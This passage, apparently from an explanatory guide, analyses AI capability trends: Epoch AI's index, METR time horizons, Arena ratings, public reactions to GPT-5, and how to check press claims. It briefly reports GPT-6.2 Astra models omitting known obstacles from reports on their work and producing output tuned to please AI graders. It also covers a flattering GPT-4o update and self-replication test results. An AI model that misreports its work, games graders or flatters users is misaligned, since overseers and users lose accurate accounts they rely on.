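To test whether a trend has changed, an evaluator compares how well the data fit one line and how well they fit two lines that meet or jump at some date. A single line from GPT-4 to Fable 5 would rise by 11 points a year and reach 137 in February 2024. The best model then, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5, and the top of its 90% range was below 129. A line fitted to all the records would spread the error more evenly, but no straight line follows the data well.

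Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they are more flexible, so the evaluator has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. One method is to simulate many series that follow a single trend with realistic scatter, and count how often two lines improve the fit as much as they do on the real data. If the evaluator searched the real data for the best break date, the simulation has to include the same search. Epoch AI split its data at the arrival of reasoning models, an event not defined by the scores, which left less room for picking a convenient date.

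The scores are also uncertain, so Epoch AI recomputes the index 500 times from resampled data, refits its lines to each version, and uses the range of slopes as its uncertainty interval.

### One record above the line

Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174, against 169 for the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before either model came out, reached about 168 by that date. Fable 5.2 was roughly 6 points above the line, which would not have reached 174 until April 2027.

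Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for that week ran from about 164 to 174, so the new record is at its upper edge. If the old trend still held, about one new record in 20 would land above the interval by luck. But luck isn't the most likely explanation, because none of the 13 earlier records missed the trend line by much more than 2 points, and Astra was already almost 4 points above it. Refitting the line with both models raises the slope from about 14 to about 16 points a year.

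Even if the score is right, it shows that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend, not that progress has become faster. Anthropic may have made a one-off advance, after which records would climb at the old rate from a higher level. In that case, the record would be about 188 by November 2027, compared with about 202 if the rate had doubled. After three months, the two cases would differ by only 3 or 4 points, about the uncertainty in one model's score. Stewart likewise calls Fable 5.2 "just one data point".

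### Trends from other testers

The UK AI Security Institute applied METR's method to hacking tasks, using experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. The institute estimates that this length doubles roughly every eight months. It calls that figure an upper bound, so the true pace may be faster. Its data end in October 2025, before most of the recent rise in METR's and Epoch AI's series.

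The institute's other trends are success rates on its own tasks. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. On simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it is a poor basis for measuring the long-run pace of progress.

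The Center for AI Safety's summer 2026 newsletter, *AISN #76*, cites two benchmarks to support its claim that capabilities are improving exponentially. One of them, the Remote Labor Index, gives models freelance-style projects and measures the share they complete to a professional standard. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% eight months later, achieved by Claude Fable 5.

That rise is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the trend. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, so more than half of the eight-month gain came from the difference between these two models. The same company released them only 12 days apart, according to Epoch AI. Ratios are also unstable when the starting score is close to zero.

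EdgeBench, from the Chinese company ByteDance, measures how quickly models improve at a task with practice. ByteDance chose tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at first, so that a higher starting score wouldn't be mistaken for faster learning. It found that learning speed doubled every three months. Choosing tasks this way could exaggerate the trend, because a newer model may have been unlucky on some first attempts and would improve on later ones even without learning. Epoch AI found little sign of learning from practice on its board-game benchmark, launched the same month, so ByteDance's result may not extend far beyond EdgeBench's tasks.

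### Tasks that are too short or too tidy

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the test tasks include some that the model usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds on 70% of them. The curve then crosses 50% beyond the data, at about 37 hours if β is 1 and about 66 hours if β is 0.6, so the estimate depends more on the assumed curve than on the model's results. Lee quotes a post by David Rein of METR stressing how noisy the recent measurements are.

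METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

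Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the original tasks are unrealistic because each is marked automatically and almost none penalize mistakes. He also thinks there were too few human testers and that they were too close to METR's circle. Naam compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

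METR says that its testers come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an insider would often be much faster. Naam accepts that this explains part of the gap, perhaps a factor of ten. His comparison is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work. If the chart exaggerated every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would be unchanged, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. He says that at OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the chart overstates the pace of progress on real research work, although four months at one company is a short record.

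*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human task times enter METR's calculation to test whether errors in those times distort the trend. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

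### Revised scores and a changing mix of models

Old points on a trend line can move when evaluators change their tasks or methods. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its first set of tasks and at about three and a half hours on the second. After METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, Lee gave the horizon as about three hours. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, then changed its statistical method, and by November scored it at 169. Stewart reports that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. Mixing scores from different editions could easily produce a false break in a trend line.

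The measured pace also depends on which models are included. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, leaving out some that were no longer available and others that had been far from the best of their time. It has also skipped some notable releases, including GPT-5.5, and warns against treating its chart as a complete record.

METR found that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Its study included models the public has never used, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump and the rate staying the same. With the internal models included, the scores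 show a faster rate of improvement instead of a single jump.

Using internal models is reasonable, since they show what the company can build, but they have no release date. If the trend rises 14 points a year, dating a model three months earlier puts it 3.5 points further above the trend. A comparison is fair only if the analyst dates public and internal models in the same way.

### A higher level or a faster rate

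New records show that capability has reached a higher level, but showing that it is rising faster requires rates from at least two periods. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Each pair of figures gives only one rate, so it shows rapid improvement on real work but not whether the improvement sped up. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of task in October than in March.

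A faster rate at one company doesn't necessarily mean a faster rate for the field. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the best models elsewhere. METR's estimate was lower when it included all developers, at 1.4 times the earlier rate, which fits this view.

Whether a trend is accelerating also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months gains more hours with each doubling, so it curves upwards on a linear chart of hours but is a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that equal steps on any such scale are equal gains in ability.

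Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 fell in that range. If Fithian is right, each doubling since o1 has required a larger gain in ability than most earlier ones did, so the shorter doubling times understate how much progress has sped up.

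## Public impressions and measured results

Most people judge a new model by headlines and a few days of use, and their verdict can be more or less favorable than the measurements. The best-documented case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* notes that people had used the name as shorthand for the next great leap since GPT-4 came out. That February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised a jump similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*.

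### The launch of GPT-5

Within weeks of GPT-5's release, New Scientist reported that its modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects these and similar headlines and argues that they are wrong.

The test results partly supported the headlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that GPT-5 came first in Arena's ranking and on Artificial Analysis's index, but usually by only a few points. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found the model level with its rivals on GPQA and behind xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The Center for AI Safety reported that GPT-5 did no better than OpenAI's o3 on several coding benchmarks.

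People who accepted these results still disagreed about what they meant. The Center for AI Safety thought GPT-4 was the better comparison and considered GPT-5 a step change over it. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. The newsletter's writer had called the release surprisingly incremental on launch day, but admitted a day later that this judgment was too hasty.

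New Scientist reported that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named two. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. GPT-5 had only 14 points left to gain, so it could not match GPT-4's 42-point gain. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it cut the failure rate from 33% to under 7%.

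Time horizons have no maximum, which makes them a fairer comparison than scores that do. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller but took 29 months rather than 34, so in both cases the horizon doubled every six to seven months. The first ratio is rough because METR put GPT-3's horizon at only nine seconds.

### The baseline decides the answer

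On Epoch AI's capability index, the size of GPT-5's gain depends on the model it is compared with. The index is defined so that GPT-5 scores 150.0. The other scores come from the summer 2026 table.

| Compared with | Released | Score | GPT-5's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o (November version) | November 2024 | 129.4 | 20.6 |
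| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |

A journalist who had used o3 the week before would have seen a gain of 3 points, while someone who remembered GPT-4 would have seen one of 24. But o3 was less than four months old and GPT-4 almost two and a half years old, so both gains imply a similar pace of progress, about 10 points per year. The estimate from o3 is less reliable because o3's score is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, which is about half the gain.

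Most people had used neither o3 nor the original GPT-4. According to CSET, Altman said that even among paying ChatGPT users, only a small percentage used a reasoning model on any given day. For everyone else, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and the index suggests a gain of about 20 points.

They would have seen that gain only when the router sent their question to the reasoning model, and the fast model can be much weaker. Epoch AI's table doesn't separate the two for GPT-5, but it does for GPT-5.5. The main model scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick-answering version, scored 143.6, a gap of about a year of progress at the recent rate. A person who used only the Instant version in May 2026 had a model that scored slightly below o3, which was a year old by then.

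This may also explain some of the viral failures. Futurism reports that users quickly found GPT-5 couldn't count the r's in "raspberry", but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for questions of this kind in their ten-domain comparison. The users may have reached a different model, phrased the question differently, or posted only the failures.

### Small steps at short intervals

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks.

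Epoch AI's index rises about 14 points a year, or about 2 points every seven weeks. The 90% intervals for the best models usually extend 2 or 3 points either side of the score, so a typical new top model isn't clearly better than the last one. But a year's gain is slightly more than the 13-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which astonished ChatGPT users in 2023 because it came all at once.

Model names also affect public impressions of progress. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for the reasoning model it announced in December 2024. The version it eventually released, as o3, scores almost 18 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the same progress would probably have looked like a leap.

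The name also led people to think that GPT-5 was a much larger model. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times the pretraining computation of the model before, and that GPT-5 had not, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that even GPT-4.5's final training run was bigger. GPT-5 therefore didn't test further scaling, and critics were wrong to see it as proof that scaling up had stopped working. Its scores also don't show that a bigger model would have done better.

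The talk of a stall came during a period of unusually fast progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizons show a similar but smaller acceleration.

People reacted to later launches with tiredness more than disappointment. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* describes a "remarkably muted" reaction to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and attributes it to new-model fatigue. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1, which was four weeks old. That gain was larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5 and came in a quarter of the time.

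### DeepSeek-R1, a model that looked better than it was

Public impressions can also overstate a model's capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

In *GPT-5*, the blogger thezvi calls that model's launch a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". Thezvi argues that DeepSeek's R1 was a good but ordinary model that impressed people partly because they misread a figure of six million dollars as its full cost. The app was also free, its writing style was fresh, and it showed the model's reasoning, which few users had seen before. By this account, GPT-5 made a worse impression because of usage limits, a faulty router, a colder style and the withdrawal of models people liked. Many users also judged it by its fast version.

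On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores 139.7 and OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scores 142.7. That 3-point gap is about the same as the one between o3 and GPT-5. Commentators treated both gaps as too small to matter, concluding from the first that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI and from the second that OpenAI had stopped improving. Thezvi treats the gap as substantial for R1 but as a small advance for GPT-5. That distinction is hard to defend on these scores alone, though there were other reasons to rate R1 lower, such as the safety testing that DeepSeek skipped.

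R1 also scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek's previous model, released less than a month earlier. People who had only used free chatbots were right to be impressed.

### Reports that a model has got worse

In 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become worse since its launch. That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared GPT-4's March and June versions. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

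Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that neither the prime-number test nor the coding test showed a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so a test of composite numbers would have reversed the result. In the coding test, the June version's programs failed because it had started to put formatting marks around them. The original researchers ran those marks along with the code and didn't check whether the code itself was correct.

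Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, what a model can do with a suitable prompt, from behaviour, what it does with a particular one. The distinction is sound, but the complaints had some basis. After Chen and colleagues added non-prime numbers to their test, accuracy still fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. Anyone whose software broke on the new formatting had a worse product, whatever the model could have done with a better prompt. Epoch AI's index gives the March version 126.2 and the June version 121.9, with overlapping ranges, so it doesn't settle whether capability fell.

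In August 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had deteriorated. In September, Anthropic confirmed in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that three faults had degraded them. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, and said that its own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

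An outside benchmark would probably have missed the first fault too. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions will include one or two of them, and getting both wrong would lower the model's score by only about one percentage point. Millions of users send enough requests to notice the fault, though they can't tell it from a change in the model or bad luck. When users complain, an evaluator should rerun the old tests on the same model identifier, on several days, and look for odd answers as well as a lower average.

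### Arena turns impressions into a rating

Arena's blind votes are meant to remove the influence of names and headlines. Users can also vote for a tie, and they learn which models wrote the two answers only after voting. Arena fits ratings to all the votes at once, so that the chance of model A beating model B comes as close as possible to

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is a model's rating. With equal ratings, each model wins half the time. A 400-point lead means winning 10 times out of 11, a 100-point lead 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead only 53%. Two models can be several places apart in the ranking and a typical user would hardly see the difference.

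Ratings based on user votes draw on new questions every day and have no answer key to leak. They also can't saturate, because they measure models against each other. But voters can't check most factual claims, and the questions they choose may be too easy to separate strong models.

Voters also reward presentation. In 2024, Arena's operators estimated how much length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, affected votes, and published a second ranking that corrects for them. GPT-4o mini fell in the corrected ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction is imperfect because some long answers win by explaining more. Developers can tune models to these preferences, as Meta did with the chat version of Llama 4 that it sent to Arena but didn't release.

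Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would then bring it back down, but only after the launch-day coverage.

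"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. Developers can train on this data, and in one experiment, adding it to a model's training raised its win rate on Arena-style questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that any developer could ask for private tests, and that the win rates came from a benchmark judged by a language model, not by Arena's voters. The point about the judge is a fair limit on the training result. But opening private tests to everyone doesn't resolve the concern about them, since a developer with more variants to test still gets more chances of a lucky score.

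GPT-5 ranked first on Arena in the same week that ChatGPT users were demanding GPT-4o back. Arena's voters were comparing single answers, and the top-rated entry was GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, according to CSET. ChatGPT users were judging a product that included a router, usage limits and a model that no longer sounded like the one they were used to.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, with excellent scores. According to thezvi, it matched Claude Fable on Epoch AI's index and scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, up from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. But most of the reactions thezvi collected were negative. Every, a company whose 30 staff try out models before release, said nobody on its team had switched to the new model. They called it a step back for writing and complained that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish.

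OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the models' writing as more direct and specific. But Altman conceded at launch that the company had "more work ahead" on making its models pleasant to work with.

Much of the praise came from people with hard problems whose answers can be checked. One user said that Astra had finished a mathematics project they had spent two months on with another model. Benchmarks mostly measure such problems, so user impressions and benchmark results agree more than the headline scores and the complaints suggest. Thezvi's explanation is that Astra is very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants, and good at producing work that an AI grader will like. If so, benchmarks that use a language model as the judge would overstate Astra's usefulness.

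The evidence for that is thin. A blogger selected the replies rather than conducting a survey, and some of the complaints may already be out of date, since one user found Astra unusable until an update and good afterwards. On the alignment part of GDPx, a test of professional work, Astra scored four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. But one of OpenAI's measurements fits the complaints. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding, from its safety documentation, that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who later discovers an unmentioned problem will trust the next report less, but a benchmark that grades only the finished product won't capture this.

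### What users notice that tests miss

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an even clearer example. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its offline tests and user trials looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway. OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage, and the users in the trial, like voters on Arena, may have enjoyed the flattery.

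With GPT-5, the same gap appeared in reverse. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies had judged new models mainly by their scores and overlooked that each release replaces something people depend on. One user quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* said that GPT-5 had forgotten it was "your best friend 2 days ago". Altman called the sudden removal of the old models a mistake, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. None of this shows that GPT-5 was less capable, but tone, steadiness and fit with existing work are real properties of a product, and a new version can lose them while its scores rise.

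Users are least likely to notice gains beyond their own needs. If the old model already answered someone's questions correctly, a better one can only be quicker or cheaper for them. Users can just as easily overlook a model's cost. Futurism's "dud" article reports that a standard test cost Princeton researchers $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Claude Opus 4.1, which was more accurate. Despite GPT-5's lower accuracy, many businesses would find a model at less than a tenth of the price the bigger improvement.

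An evaluator can use complaints to decide what to test. If someone says that a new version writes worse, the evaluator can run both versions on a few dozen real writing tasks and have people who do that kind of work choose between the results without knowing which version produced them. If the preference for the old version disappears when the names are hidden, the complaint was probably a reaction to the launch rather than to the writing.

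### Checking a press claim

A typical claim names a winner, a loser and a difference. For example, the full headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. The article includes the information a reader needs to test that claim.

Astra led by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 122 multistep professional tasks. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning effort, while Fable ran at its maximum, where it costs most. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a customer would pay for similar work from Fable at a lower setting.

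Fable's score covered only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine where a fallback model was used. Including them would probably not have closed the gap, since Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine than on the rest.

A bigger worry is that the lead could be due to chance. With 122 tasks, the standard error of the lead can be about 4.5 points, so the lead could be only 1.2 standard errors. Scores probably vary less than that with partial credit, but the claim that one model "beats" the other would still need support from repeated runs or task-by-task results. The claim also comes from the winning model's developer.

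The figures may also change after the article appears. Several in the GPT-6 Astra launch post changed within about a day, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). If an article's figures don't match the launch page, an archived copy of the page can help show whether the journalist made an error or the figures changed later.

Quotations need the same care. In its article on the supposed wall, the Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying it made sense that people would focus on applications over abstract ideas like general intelligence. It left out his next sentence, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. According to Obsolete, the newspaper restored the sentence after he complained but didn't mention the change.

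Enthusiastic claims can be wrong in the same ways as gloomy ones. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, some people took its early results as proof that humanity had crossed a threshold. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus agreed that the model was amazing but accused them of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Marcus is a habitual sceptic who had also seen diminishing returns in GPT-5, but his objection is sound.
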